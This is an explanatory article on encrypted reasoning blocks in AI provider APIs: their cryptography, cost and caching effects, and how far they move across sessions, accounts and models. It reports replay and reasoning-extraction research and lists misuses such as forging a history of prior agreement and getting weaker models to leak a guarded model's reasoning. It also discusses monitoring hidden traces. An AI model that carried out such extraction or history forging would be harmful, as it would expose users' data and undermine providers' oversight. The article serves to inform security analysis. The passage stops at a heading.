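# Portable reasoning states in AI agents: convenience against security

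## What a reasoning block is and why the client carries it

A reasoning block is a piece of data that contains an AI model's intermediate reasoning in encrypted form. The model's provider sends the block to the program that called the model. The program keeps it and sends it back with its next request, so that the model can continue where it left off. Anthropic (which calls them thinking blocks), OpenAI (reasoning items) and Google (thought signatures) all use such blocks in the interfaces they sell to developers.

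When the client carries the reasoning block, the provider doesn't have to store the reasoning, and developers have considerable freedom in how they run a conversation. But developers also hold text that only the provider can read, even though it may contain their users' data. In 2026 researchers showed that a block from one conversation often worked in another conversation, under another account, or with another model. There is therefore a trade-off between how freely a block can move and how safe it is to hand out.

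### Traces and summaries

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. An ordinary chat model starts on its answer at once. A reasoning model first generates a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, in which it restates the problem, tries approaches and checks intermediate results. It then writes the visible answer with the trace as part of its input. *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation, gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Claude, Anthropic's model, runs Euclid's algorithm (1071 = 2 × 462 + 147, then 462 = 3 × 147 + 21, then 147 = 7 × 21 + 0) and then answers 21.

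The reasoning that the developer sees in that example is a summary. A separate model writes it, and the reasoning model never receives it. Anthropic offers no setting that returns the raw trace, and its newer models by default return no summary either, only an empty text field.

Developers still pay for the whole trace. *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes a test in which OpenAI asked its o4-mini model for a joke. The model generated 148 tokens, and 128 of them were reasoning that the caller could not see. OpenAI says harder problems can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens.

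### A model call has no memory

Developers reach these models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The developer's program is the client, and the provider's machines are the server. OpenAI describes each text-generation request as "independent and stateless", meaning that nothing from one request is available in the next unless somebody arranges otherwise. A chat program therefore sends the entire conversation again with each new message.

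Resending the visible messages works reasonably well for plain conversation. It works less well when the model stops mid-task because it needs something from outside, such as a web search or a booking. The model then outputs a tool request, the client runs the tool and returns the result, and the model continues. This cycle is called a tool loop, and one user instruction can trigger dozens of rounds, each a separate API request. The reasoning behind the tool request isn't in the visible messages, so it's lost in the next round unless the client or server has kept it.

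Google's *Thought signatures* describes a task that takes three requests. A user asks the model to check the status of flight AA100 and, if it is delayed, to book a taxi for two hours before. The developer has given the model two tools, one that looks up a flight by its number and one that books a taxi for a given time.

| Request | What the client sends | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's instruction and descriptions of the two tools | A call to the flight tool for AA100, with signature A attached |
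| 2 | Everything in request 1, the flight call with signature A, and the result: delayed, departing at 12 PM | A call to the taxi tool for 10 AM, with signature B attached |
| 3 | Everything in request 2 (signature A included), the taxi call with signature B, and the result: booking successful | A text answer for the user |

The client sends signature A back to the server twice, in requests 2 and 3, because each request has to rebuild the whole history. Google doesn't show the text behind the signature, but it might contain a plan such as "if the flight is late, take the new departure time and subtract two hours". Without the signature, the model would have to work that out again from the instruction once the flight result arrived. In a case this small it probably could. OpenAI acknowledges this about a similar toy example with the weather in Paris, and the measured gains come from longer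 tasks.

Google counts all three requests as one turn made up of three steps. A turn starts with the latest message the user wrote, and a tool result doesn't start a new one. Within the current turn, the server checks that the first tool call of every step still has its signature, and rejects the request if one is missing. If the model makes two tool calls at once, say for the weather in Paris and in London, only the first gets a signature. Answers without a tool call can also have signatures. Google recommends returning these but doesn't require it, and warns that quality may drop without them.

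This check is mainly meant to keep the model's work coherent. Google even lets developers turn it off by filling the field with a fixed placeholder, for example when earlier tool calls came from another company's model and have no signature. However, Google strongly discourages inserting such calls.

Anthropic's rules are similar. It treats a tool loop as a single response that Claude has interrupted, and it requires the client to return every thinking block from that response unmodified and in the original order. Outside tool loops, the client may leave out thinking blocks from earlier turns, though Anthropic recommends sending them all.

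### Four places to put the reasoning

Once a trace exists, the provider can throw it away, store it, or give it to the client in readable or encrypted form. Providers have used all four options within the last two years, and some APIs combine them.

For a while, it was normal to discard reasoning between turns. With o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI dropped the reasoning at the end of each turn and passed only the visible messages into the next one. OpenAI says it trained those models to answer best without the old reasoning. Anthropic did the same with Opus models before Opus 4.5 and Sonnet models before Sonnet 4.6, and its API stripped out any old blocks a client sent back. Newer Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family now keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default. Discarding reasoning inside a tool loop was never recommended, even with o3.

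The server can also hold the reasoning, as OpenAI's Responses API does by default. The client sends the identifier of the previous response instead of the reasoning itself, and the server retrieves everything that belongs to that response, including the reasoning. OpenAI saves these responses for 30 days unless the developer turns storage off, but the limit doesn't apply to items attached to a longer-lived "conversation" object. This leaves a copy of the customer's data with the provider, which some organizations can't accept for legal or contractual reasons. These organizations have a zero data retention arrangement, under which the provider keeps none of their inputs and outputs after answering.

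The simplest solution would be to give the client plain text. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines already has the trace in plain text. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also returned it this way. A sample response in Anthropic's documentation from that time shows a readable passage on prime numbers next to a long string in a field named "signature". Plain text lets users see exactly what a log contains before they share it, but a competitor can read it just as easily. And unless the provider adds a check, the client could rewrite the reasoning before sending it back, and the model would continue from reasoning it didn't produce.

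The remaining option is encryption. OpenAI introduced encrypted reasoning items for customers who could not let it store anything. When the client sends one, OpenAI's server decrypts it in memory without writing it to disk, uses it for the next response and discards it. The server immediately encrypts any new reasoning and returns it to the client. At first developers had to request the encrypted field, but by late 2026 OpenAI included it automatically whenever storage was off.

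Anthropic puts an encrypted copy of the full trace into every thinking block, even when the block's readable text is empty. The copy is stored in the field Anthropic still calls a signature. The server reconstructs the reasoning from this copy and ignores anything a client types into the empty text field.

Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, point to the cost of storing reasoning on the server as a reason to have the client carry it. The cryptographer Matthew Green gives a broader list of reasons in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026): API conversations are often not persistent sessions, some customers forbid retention, and many client programs manage the history themselves. OpenAI cited customers' retention restrictions. Storage cost is a plausible motive, but the suggestion comes from outside researchers, and OpenAI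 stores responses for a month by default, which suggests that the cost isn't prohibitive. Client-carried state also lets any server with the right key answer the next request without first finding out where the last one went.

### Why providers hide traces at all

Providers encrypt the traces because they don't want people to read them. OpenAI explained why it hides them in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, its first reasoning model. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace for signs of trouble, such as a model manipulating its user.

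The monitoring argument starts from the premise that a trace is only useful for monitoring if the model writes it freely. OpenAI therefore didn't want to train the model to keep its trace polite or compliant with policy. A company can publish a text that it monitors, but a trace without this training may contain things OpenAI would not want to show users, so it hid the trace and showed a summary. OpenAI acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

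OpenAI didn't elaborate on competitive advantage. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, read the phrase as a wish to stop other companies from training their models on the reasoning OpenAI had paid to develop. As a developer who wants to understand what the models he builds on are doing, he was unhappy with the decision. His reading has held up well, at least for the industry. Training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, and a step-by-step trace contains far more to learn from than a bare answer. Anthropic says explicitly in *Preserved thinking*, a support article on its newer restrictions, that it encrypts thinking blocks to prevent distillation.

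Anthropic was more open at first, letting users read the model's thinking when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. It warned at the time that attackers might study the visible thinking to find better ways around Claude's safeguards. It also reported that models very often act on factors they don't mention in their thinking, which makes a readable trace weaker evidence about a model's behaviour than it looks. When its safety systems flagged part of the reasoning, Anthropic returned that part as an encrypted "redacted" block, which the client had to send back like any other block.

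Encrypting the full thinking had been the exception, but it became standard with the Claude 4 models, released in May 2025. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned the full thinking output, whereas Claude 4 models return a summary and put the encrypted full thinking in the signature field.

### How authenticated encryption works

A provider that has the client store reasoning blocks wants to prevent the client from reading the text or changing it without detection. Authenticated encryption does both. The mechanism is easiest to follow with a toy example, though one this simple is far too weak for real use.

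Suppose the entire trace is one number, the hour 10 for the taxi. The provider has a secret key that never leaves its servers. For each message it also picks a fresh number, the nonce, which doesn't have to be secret. The server uses the key and the nonce to compute a number that looks random to everybody else, say 47. It adds this number to the trace and gets 10 + 47 = 57. The client receives this result, the ciphertext, along with the nonce. When the block comes back, the server computes 47 again, subtracts it and recovers the 10.

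The server has to use a new nonce for each message. If it used 47 for a second message and sent out 60, anyone could see that the two hours are three apart without knowing either of them.

The client can't read the message, but it can still alter it. If it changes 57 to 58, the server will decrypt that to 11, and the client will have moved the taxi by an hour without learning the time. To prevent this, the server also computes a tag, a kind of checksum that depends on the key, the nonce and the ciphertext. Suppose the tag for 57 is 8302. When a block arrives, the server computes the tag again and checks that the two match. The tag for 58 would almost certainly be different, so the server would refuse the block without decrypting it. The client can't produce the matching tag because it lacks the key. Real tags are commonly 128 bits long, so a blind guess has one chance in 2<sup>128</sup> of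 being right.

The tag can cover further information that the encryption doesn't hide, the associated data. An account number is a typical choice. In the usual notation, with key *K*, nonce *N*, associated data *A* and message *P*, the server computes

(*C*, *T*) = Encrypt(*K*, *N*, *A*, *P*)

and sends out the ciphertext *C* and the tag *T*. Later, Decrypt(*K*, *N*, *A*, *C*, *T*) yields *P* if the tag fits and an error if it doesn't. A change to any one of the inputs produces the error.

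This check doesn't detect replay. Suppose the client saves the nonce, the 57 and the 8302, and sends all three a week later in an unrelated conversation. The tag still matches because the numbers used to compute it haven't changed. The server can verify that it made the block and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the block belongs in this conversation.

Associated data can close part of this gap, depending on where the server gets the data. If the server fills in *A* from the account making the current request, a block made for account 17 will fail under account 23. If it reads "17" from the block's header, the block will pass under any account. An account number also doesn't stop account 17 from using its own block twice or in the wrong conversation.

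### What the blocks seem to contain

Outsiders have to partly guess how closely the real blocks follow this scheme because, according to Panfilov and colleagues, no provider had described its cryptography in any detail as of July 2026. Most of what outsiders know about the format goes back to Green, who saw an error message about an invalid signature in a thinking block while setting up an AI agent and spent a weekend finding out what the signature was for.

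He found that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's blocks contain a long, random-looking string. He thought it was authenticated ciphertext because it got longer when the model reasoned more, and because the API returned a recognizable error when he altered any part of it and sent it back. The API accepted unaltered blocks, even in contexts where they didn't belong, as one would expect if the authentication tag covers the content but not the context.

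Green's best guess was that OpenAI's blocks follow Fernet, a public standard for encrypted tokens, and he labelled his diagram of a GPT-5.5 block as partly a guess. A Fernet token consists of a version number, a creation time, a random starting value (which serves as the nonce), the ciphertext and an authentication code. It has no field for associated data.

A sample item in OpenAI's o3 tutorial gives the guess some support. Read as a Fernet token, its opening characters decode to the correct version number and a creation time of 22:27 UTC on 11 May 2025. The item's separate, unencrypted identifier begins with a timestamp one second earlier. Such a coincidence is very unlikely, so the outer layout was probably Fernet's, at least in 2025. The sample doesn't show what OpenAI puts inside the encrypted part or whether later models use the same layout.

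Anthropic's format is more elaborate, and Green thought it needlessly complicated. Despite the field's name, he found no digital signature in it after running several tests on a 64-byte portion that looked like one. (Anyone can verify a digital signature with a public key, whereas only the holder of the secret key can check a tag.) Several opaque fields are bound together, so he could neither change one of them nor swap in the matching field from a different block. He could alter the remaining fields freely. The nonces appeared to be 12 bytes long, which suggests AES-GCM or ChaCha20-Poly1305, the two most common methods of authenticated encryption. Green thought 12 bytes was probably a bit short. If a provider picks such nonces at random and encrypts a huge number of blocks under a single key, two blocks will eventually share a nonce and leak information in the same way as the 57 and the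 60 above.

Panfilov and colleagues describe the same general structure for the providers they studied: a header, then the nonce, the tag and the ciphertext. Depending on the provider, the header can identify the model, the block type, the format version and the key the server should use. This description relies on Green's, so it doesn't independently confirm it.

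## What carrying reasoning forward gains

A model that gets its earlier reasoning back can stick to its plan and doesn't have to work out the same things twice. When the client carries that reasoning, the provider also stores less, and a developer can stop a task and resume it later. The evidence for these gains is uneven. The cost savings follow from published prices, but the best-known evidence for quality is a single figure from OpenAI.

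### Keeping to a plan across tool calls

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a failing login test. In its first call, the model considers three causes, rules out two, and concludes that the program probably never renews an expired login token. It then requests the file that handles logins. The visible history now contains only the user's instruction and the file request. If the reasoning trace is not carried forward, the model reads the file with no record of why it requested it. It can often infer the reason, but it may also return to a cause it had already ruled out, or switch to a different repair after editing half the files for the first one.

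Google calls a thought signature a "save state" for this reason. Google says the signature also lets the model check the reasoning behind a tool call, but gives no measurements.

OpenAI says in its developer article on o3 and o4-mini that including reasoning items improved results on SWE-bench by about 3% with the same prompt and setup. The article's sample output dates from 11 May 2025. SWE-bench tests models on real bug reports from open-source software projects, using the projects' own tests to check the fixes.

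This figure is weak evidence for a small gain, and it comes from a company that was encouraging developers to move to its newer API. OpenAI doesn't say which of the two models it tested, how many problems it used, how often it repeated the test, or whether 3% means three percentage points. Suppose it ran the common 500-problem version once with reasoning items and once without, and the model solved about 70% each time. Luck alone would typically shift one score by about √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or two percentage points, and the gap between two independent scores by about three. A gain of three points would then be no larger than the noise. Using the same problems in both runs reduces the noise somewhat, and OpenAI may well have averaged over many runs, which would reduce it further.

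The effect could also be larger on long tasks, since a model that fixes a bug in three tool calls has little planning to lose. The 3% average doesn't show whether it is.

### Reasoning from earlier turns

OpenAI measured the 3% within tool loops. It is less clear whether old reasoning still helps after the user has received an answer and asked something new, and providers have changed their minds about it.

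| Models | What happens to reasoning from earlier turns |
|---|---|
| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | The server ignores it by default |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family | The model uses it by default, and developers can turn this off |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | The model can use it |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier Claude models | The server removes it |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude models numbered 4.6 or higher | The model keeps it, and Anthropic bills it as input |
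| Google's Gemini 3 models | Google tells developers to return it, but only enforces this for tool calls in the current turn |

OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to answer best without old reasoning and later changed its default, which suggests that the benefit of keeping old reasoning depends on training. A model whose training rarely included old reasoning has had little opportunity to learn to use it. If the benefit does depend on training, test results from 2025 models are weak evidence of whether 2026 models benefit.

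Some developers doubt that old reasoning is worth the space. In an OpenAI forum thread, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API (cookbook)*, one participant asked what a model gains when its past reasoning fills up later inputs. He argued that tool calls have to stay in the history but reasoning doesn't. He didn't offer a test, but old traces do take up part of the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. OpenAI suggests limiting the model to the current turn's reasoning when it no longer needs the older items.

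Anthropic reports the closest thing to a null result. When a conversation gets too long, developers can replace all of it, including Claude's earlier thinking, with a plain summary. Anthropic says that for most workloads this performs about as well as more elaborate schemes, some of which keep recent turns word for word. It also says it trains Claude on long tasks this way. If Anthropic is right, old thinking adds little once Claude has a good summary.

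However, Anthropic gives no data for this claim, which appears on a page asking developers to adapt to new restrictions on thinking blocks. Anthropic therefore has a reason to play down what developers lose. It also tells them not to compact while a tool call is unfinished.

Open-weight models would allow a cleaner test, because anyone can run the same task with and without the reasoning trace and change nothing else. But the software that runs the model has to pass the trace back to it intact. On the forum of vLLM, a widely used program for running such models, an automated assistant answered the question *can we preserve reasoning state across turns for multi-turn conversations for gpt-oss*. It said that vLLM could now pass back the reasoning of gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, as an ordinary text field, after developers had fixed a bug that dropped some of it. A bot's answer is a weak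 source, but it suggests that someone testing an open-weight model may be losing some of its reasoning without realizing it.

### Paying for the same thinking twice

OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, an older version of its developer guide, says that returning all reasoning items in a tool loop gives better results "in the most token-efficient manner", but it doesn't say how many tokens this saves. The saving depends on how much reasoning the model would otherwise have to repeat.

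OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. OpenAI guaranteed this promotional price only until 21 November 2026, but output tokens also cost five times as much as input tokens for its GPT-6 Astra ($50 and $10).

Suppose an agent completes a task in ten steps and generates 2,000 new reasoning tokens in each. If the client sends back every earlier block, the second step has 2,000 old reasoning tokens in its input, the third has 4,000, and the tenth has 18,000. The total is

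2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 9) = 90,000 input tokens,

which costs $0.36. If the client drops the blocks instead, suppose the model spends 2,000 extra tokens in each of the last nine steps recovering what it had already worked out. That makes 18,000 output tokens, which also cost $0.36.

At these prices, the two approaches cost the same at ten steps. Resending is cheaper only with fewer steps, because the number of resent tokens grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, while the rethinking grows in proportion to it. The break-even point depends just as much on the assumed amount of rethinking, and falls to five steps if the model needs only 1,000 tokens to recover.

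The example leaves out the instructions, tool results and visible answers, which both approaches have to send, and the $0.40 for the ten steps' new reasoning, which the developer pays either way. It also assumes that both approaches succeed equally often. A repair that fails because the plan was lost could easily cost more than the few cents at stake here.

### Why an unchanged history is cheaper

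Developers rarely pay the full input price for text they have sent before. When a model reads a prompt, it calculates numbers called keys and values for each token, which it uses to process later tokens. With prompt caching, the provider saves these numbers for a while, and if the next request starts with exactly the same text, the model continues from them. Because each token's numbers depend on everything before it, a change near the beginning of the prompt makes all the saved numbers after it useless.

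On GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to write text into the cache. Reading it back costs 0.1 times the normal price on most of these models and 0.05 times on a few of the newest. At the 0.1 rate, sending the same text in ten requests costs 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the normal price of sending it once, compared with ten times without caching.

In the ten-step example, each of the first nine reasoning blocks enters the cache once, when the client first sends it back. Those 18,000 tokens cost $0.09 at $5 per million. The remaining 72,000 resent tokens are read from the cache at $0.40 per million and cost just under $0.03.

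| Approach | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Resend all blocks, no caching | 90,000 input | $0.36 |
| Drop the blocks and rethink | 18,000 output | $0.36 |
| Resend all blocks, with caching | 18,000 written, 72,000 read | $0.12 |

With caching, resending wins unless the model could recover with fewer than about 660 tokens per step. The advantage doesn't last forever, however. For *n* steps, cached resending costs

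[1.25 + 0.05 × (*n* − 2)] / 5

times as much as rethinking 2,000 tokens per step. The ratio is 0.33 at ten steps and reaches 1 at 77. OpenAI also doubles Sol's input price for long contexts, which would make very long histories less attractive still. An agent that runs for hundreds of steps needs some way to shorten its history, even if every block in it is useful.

All this assumes that every request can reuse its saved text. The text before each saving point has to be at least 1,024 tokens long, and the next request has to arrive before the saved entry expires, which on these models is at least 30 minutes after its last use. The request also has to reach a machine that holds the entry.

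Reasoning blocks affect caching in a second way, because they are part of the text that has to match. The model o3, for example, used its reasoning during a turn and dropped it at the end. The saved numbers covered the instruction, the reasoning and the tool call, in that order. In the next turn the reasoning was missing, so the match ended where the reasoning had been, and the model had to process everything after that point again.

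In the same May 2025 article, OpenAI reports that cache use rose from 40% to 80% in its tests when it switched from its older Completions API to the Responses API. Cached input for o4-mini cost 75% less than normal input. If the percentages refer to the share of input tokens read from the cache, the input bill fell from 70% of the full price to 40%, a saving of about 43%. However, OpenAI compared two whole APIs and doesn't say what tasks it ran or how much of the improvement came from the reasoning items. The models it tested also cleared their reasoning after every turn, so models that keep it might do better.

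Caching also saves time. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* describes a test in which a staff member ran a series of prompts 2,300 times and compared cached with uncached requests. With caching, the first token of the answer arrived 7% sooner for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 67% sooner for prompts of more than 150,000 tokens. The benefit is therefore largest for the long histories that agents build up.

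A developer can lose the benefit of caching without changing any reasoning block. In Anthropic's example with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the first request in a conversation stored 1,370 tokens in the cache, and the second read all of them back. The third request raised the limit on thinking from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. It read nothing from the cache and stored the same 1,370 tokens again, because the limit is part of the text the model receives.

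Dropping old reasoning to save money can backfire in the same way. In another OpenAI forum thread, *Does the responses API need reasoning summary from previous calls?*, a developer working under zero data retention asked whether to send back only the encrypted part of each item. A participant replied that the developer could leave the summary empty because the model doesn't read it, but warned that removing the encrypted part a few turns later would break the cache. Developers can avoid this by dropping reasoning immediately or not at all, and the simplest option is to send back whatever they received.

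Caching doesn't always work as developers expect, either. In *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, a developer reported no cache hits on GPT-5.6 for an application that sent about 40,000 tokens of fixed text followed by a short new question. Nobody has verified the report, but OpenAI's current documentation suggests an explanation. Earlier models saved the text at regular intervals, whereas GPT-5.6 by default saves it only at the end of the latest suitable message. If the fixed text and the question are in the same message, the saved text includes the question and won't match a request with a different one. The developer can fix this by marking where the fixed text ends. A tool loop is less likely to have this problem because each request repeats the previous one with new text added at the end.

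### Less storage, and runs that can stop and resume

Cost is secondary for customers who require zero data retention, because they cannot use state held on the server. Before OpenAI offered encrypted reasoning items, these customers could not carry reasoning from one tool call to the next. Now they can have the same continuity as other customers, provided their client sends everything back.

Even with storage turned off, the provider can still hold some data between requests in the prompt cache. OpenAI says the cache contains the keys and values rather than the text itself, and that it may keep them in encrypted form on the machines that run the model. On older models that offer a choice of retention setting, customers with zero data retention get the shorter one by default. Their entries usually disappear after 5 to 10 minutes without use, and after an hour at most. Other customers' entries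 can last up to 24 hours. An organization that needs a strict guarantee should ask about the cache as well as stored responses.

Carrying the state also makes long runs easier to resume after an interruption. Each request contains the whole history, so a client that saves its latest request to disk has a checkpoint. If the program crashes or a person takes until the next morning to approve an action, the client can load the file and continue. It can also go back to an earlier checkpoint and try a different approach, with the model's reasoning up to that point intact. Server-held state allows some of this too, but the developer depends on how long the provider keeps the responses.

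After a long pause the cache will probably be empty, so the client has to pay to fill it again. In the ten-step example, that would cost about $0.09 for the 18,000 reasoning tokens, much less than generating them again. For 2.5 times the input price, OpenAI also sells a cache entry that lasts at least 12 hours. If a run pauses once for several hours, two ordinary writes cost 2.5 times the input price in total, and the longer entry costs 2.6 times, including one read. With two such pauses within the 12 hours, three ordinary writes cost 3.75 times the input price, and the longer entry costs 2.7 times, including two reads.

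### Compaction items

A long agent run eventually has to drop some of its history. A developer can have a model write a readable summary, as Anthropic recommends. OpenAI also offers to compact the history on its server and return an encrypted compaction item, which it says carries the important state and reasoning forward in fewer tokens.

The developer sets a threshold, for instance 200,000 tokens. When the conversation passes it, the server compresses the earlier material into a compaction item, includes the item in its response and continues the task. The client can then delete everything before the item and send back only the rest. This works with storage turned off. Developers who want more control can trigger compaction themselves, or send the whole conversation to a separate endpoint that returns a shorter version. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes a similar service, in which one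 item stands for the entire earlier conversation.

A reasoning block accompanies a visible history that the developer still has in full. A compaction item can replace that history, so if the server leaves out a detail, the model can no longer look it up. The developer can't check for omissions in advance because the item is opaque. With a readable summary, the developer can check for them, and can also edit the summary or give it to another company's model.

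OpenAI's guide gives no figures for how much compaction shortens the history or how well the model performs afterwards. Compaction resets the cache from the first changed token onward, so compacting too often wastes some of the money it saves. It also has to happen early enough, because OpenAI's separate endpoint and xAI's service can only shorten a conversation that still fits into the model's context window.

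### Passing caches between models

The model has to process reasoning blocks and compaction items again unless their keys and values are still in the cache. Some researchers have tried passing the keys and values from one model to another without turning them into text first.

One such method, Cache-to-Cache, trains a small network to translate one model's cache into a form that a different model can use. Another, LatentMAS, needs no extra training. Several agents run the same underlying model, and each passes its cache to the next, including intermediate "thoughts" that the model never wrote out in words. Both 2025 papers report better accuracy and faster responses than when the models exchanged text, but these results are self-reported and come from open-weight models.

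Neither method could simply replace the reasoning blocks in a commercial API. Both need access to the models' internals, which providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give customers. A translation network works only for the pair of models it was trained on. Caches are also large. In a model with 32 layers, 8 sets of keys and values per layer and 128 numbers in each key and value, a single token needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers. At two bytes per number, a 2,000-token trace takes up about 262 megabytes, compared with roughly 8 kilobytes as text. Two machines in the same data centre could exchange that much quickly, but a client would have to upload it again over the internet with every request.

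A cache is also harder to inspect than an encrypted reasoning block. The provider can decrypt the block, read the reasoning trace, and run a safety monitor on it. If models exchange reasoning that was never put into words, even the provider has no text to read.

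## How far a reasoning block can travel

An encrypted reasoning block is only a few kilobytes, so a client can save it, copy it or email it to somebody else. Whether it then works depends on what the server checks besides the authentication tag, which varies by provider.

A reasoning block's portability is the range of places where the server accepts it and the model reads it. Each way of moving a block can be used honestly or dishonestly.

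| Where the block goes | Legitimate use | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Elsewhere in the same session | Editing or shortening the history | Faking a history in which the model has already agreed to a request |
| Another session | Resuming a task, or trying a different continuation | Moving the reasoning into a conversation designed to expose it |
| Another account | Changing how one pays, sharing work in a team, or spreading requests over several accounts | Exploiting blocks from a stranger's published log, or reselling pooled subscriptions |
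| Another model | Switching to a cheaper or newer model mid-task | Getting a less guarded model to repeat a guarded model's reasoning |
| Another product or cloud | Continuing when one cloud is down or full | Choosing the service with the weakest checks |

Panfilov and colleagues describe portability across sessions, users and models as increasingly permissive, but a block that crosses one of these boundaries can fail at another. For example, a server might let GPT-5.6 read a GPT-5 block but reject it when a different customer sends it.

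One developer described running into these limits in the OpenAI forum thread *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*. He wanted to resume conversations after OpenAI's 30-day storage period and to move them between projects mid-conversation. He couldn't, because OpenAI doesn't return encrypted reasoning for stored responses, and the background processing he used requires storage.

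Moving between accounts is the hardest case to judge. In the thread *Unable to use apikey to resume a session that was chatgpt*, a user of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had reached the weekly limit of a ChatGPT subscription about two days before it reset. The user tried to continue the session with a pay-per-use API key, but OpenAI rejected the encrypted content. The user could start a new session, but without the earlier work.

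Resellers want the same feature. In *Chinese Codex API Resellers Have a New Problem*, Schmalbach describes services that sell cheap access to Codex by spreading customers' requests over many ChatGPT subscriptions. When one subscription reaches its limit, the service switches to another. OpenAI told Congress in February that Chinese companies had used such networks to collect outputs for distillation. You can't tell from a block whether the person moving it between accounts is a subscriber who hit a limit or a reseller with hundreds of logins.

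### Green's replay tests

For *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, published on 29 May 2026, Green tested several of these boundaries with OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs. The APIs rejected altered blocks but accepted unaltered ones that he sent back out of order, in a different session or from a different account. OpenAI's blocks also worked with other OpenAI models, but Green writes that the Claude models "got fussy" about this.

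A request can succeed without an error even if the model never read the block, because the server may decrypt a block, find it valid and then leave it out of the text the model receives. According to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, the API may remove thinking blocks and continue without an error if a developer turns thinking on or off in the middle of a tool loop. OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 also ignored reasoning from earlier turns by default. Green therefore distinguished between a block the server accepts and one that is "semantically active", meaning its content influences the model.

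To show that the model reads the block, a tester needs it to produce something it could only have got from there. Green had one session reason about a social security number, then sent the block to a new session under a different account. GPT-5.5 produced the same number there without any prompting. A US social security number has nine digits, so a random guess would match about once in a billion tries. Unless the number was a stock example the model might have produced anyway, the model must have read the block.

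Such successes were rare, though Green gives no success rate. Most replayed blocks had no visible effect, but these failures are hard to interpret because a model can read its earlier reasoning and have no reason to mention it. Green also asked models to think about a secret without revealing it, then tried to extract the secret in a new session. The models mostly did not reveal it. The instruction to keep the secret may have carried over inside the block, or the second model may never have read the block. Panfilov and colleagues later recovered hidden text reliably.

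Green reported his findings to both companies. OpenAI replied that it couldn't reproduce them. He then sent scripts, but they arrived too late to change that response. Anthropic saw no security implications in replay, but said it might add a warning to its developer documentation. Green thought Anthropic's decision was reasonable, but he still wanted both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts, even without a known way to exploit them.

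### Whether each provider uses a single key

Green concluded that each provider probably uses one key for all its customers. If each account had its own key and the server chose the key by sender, it would use account 23's key to check a block that was made for account 17 but sent by account 23. The tag wouldn't match, and the server would return an error. Green got no error, so the server can't have been choosing the key by sender.

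There could still be more than one key. The server might read the block's header to see which key it needs, and Panfilov and colleagues say that some headers contain a key identifier. They agree with Green that providers appear to use a single key, but replay should work under either design.

Whether a provider uses one key for all customers or a separate key for each matters to customers with zero data retention, because the only lasting copy of their reasoning is in the blocks they hold. A thief who stole a shared key could read any customer's blocks they could find. Green worried about this, especially because he believed the key rarely changes. If each customer had a separate key, a thief would have to steal the keys one by one, and the provider could make a departing customer's blocks permanently unreadable by deleting that customer's key.

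Panfilov and colleagues also infer that storing reasoning on the client requires blocks to be portable across contexts, users and models. This seems too strong, because a server that stores no reasoning can still check a block against the account making the request. They acknowledge that providers could limit this portability.

### Which models could read which blocks in July 2026

Panfilov and colleagues tested pairs of models from the same provider in early July 2026, through the Anthropic API, the OpenAI API and Google AI Studio. They counted a pair as compatible only if the second model interacted with the first model's reasoning, a stricter test than the absence of an error.

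| Model that made the block | Models that could read it |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Only Fable 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | All of these, and Fable 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna | All three |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, o4-mini | The model itself and the three GPT-5.6 models |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Pro, Robotics 1.6, 3.5 Flash, 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash Lite | All six |

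OpenAI's reasoning blocks could move from an older generation to GPT-5.6 but not back. Within GPT-5.6 they could move between any of the three models, including from Sol down to Luna, the least capable. Google's blocks moved freely among the six models in the table, although 3.1 Flash Lite didn't respond to reasoning from the older Gemini 2.5 series. Robotics 1.6 could read that reasoning.

Fable 5 was the only Claude model whose reasoning blocks the others couldn't read, while it could read all of theirs. A developer can therefore switch a conversation to Fable 5 without losing any reasoning, but not from Fable 5 to another model. The restriction prevents a weaker model from revealing Fable 5's reasoning. It also prevents a developer from having Fable 5 plan a task and Haiku carry it out with the reasoning intact.

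Anthropic later documented the same one-way rule for Fable 5.1. Each thinking block records the model that made it, and no earlier model reads Fable 5.1's blocks. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 read each other's blocks and those of other Claude models, but that no other model reads theirs.

The Claude results don't fit well with Green's remark that Claude models did not always accept each other's blocks. He doesn't say which Claude models he tried, and Anthropic might have changed something between May and July. The block's position could also explain the difference. Panfilov and colleagues found that a block in an earlier turn works only with models that keep their earlier reasoning, so the same pair of models could seem compatible in one test and incompatible in another.

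The table covers a single month. Panfilov and colleagues informed the providers of their extraction attacks, which no longer worked by August. We can't infer from this that the blocks had become less portable, because a provider could also have stopped the attacks by training its models not to repeat hidden reasoning.

### OpenAI's organisation error

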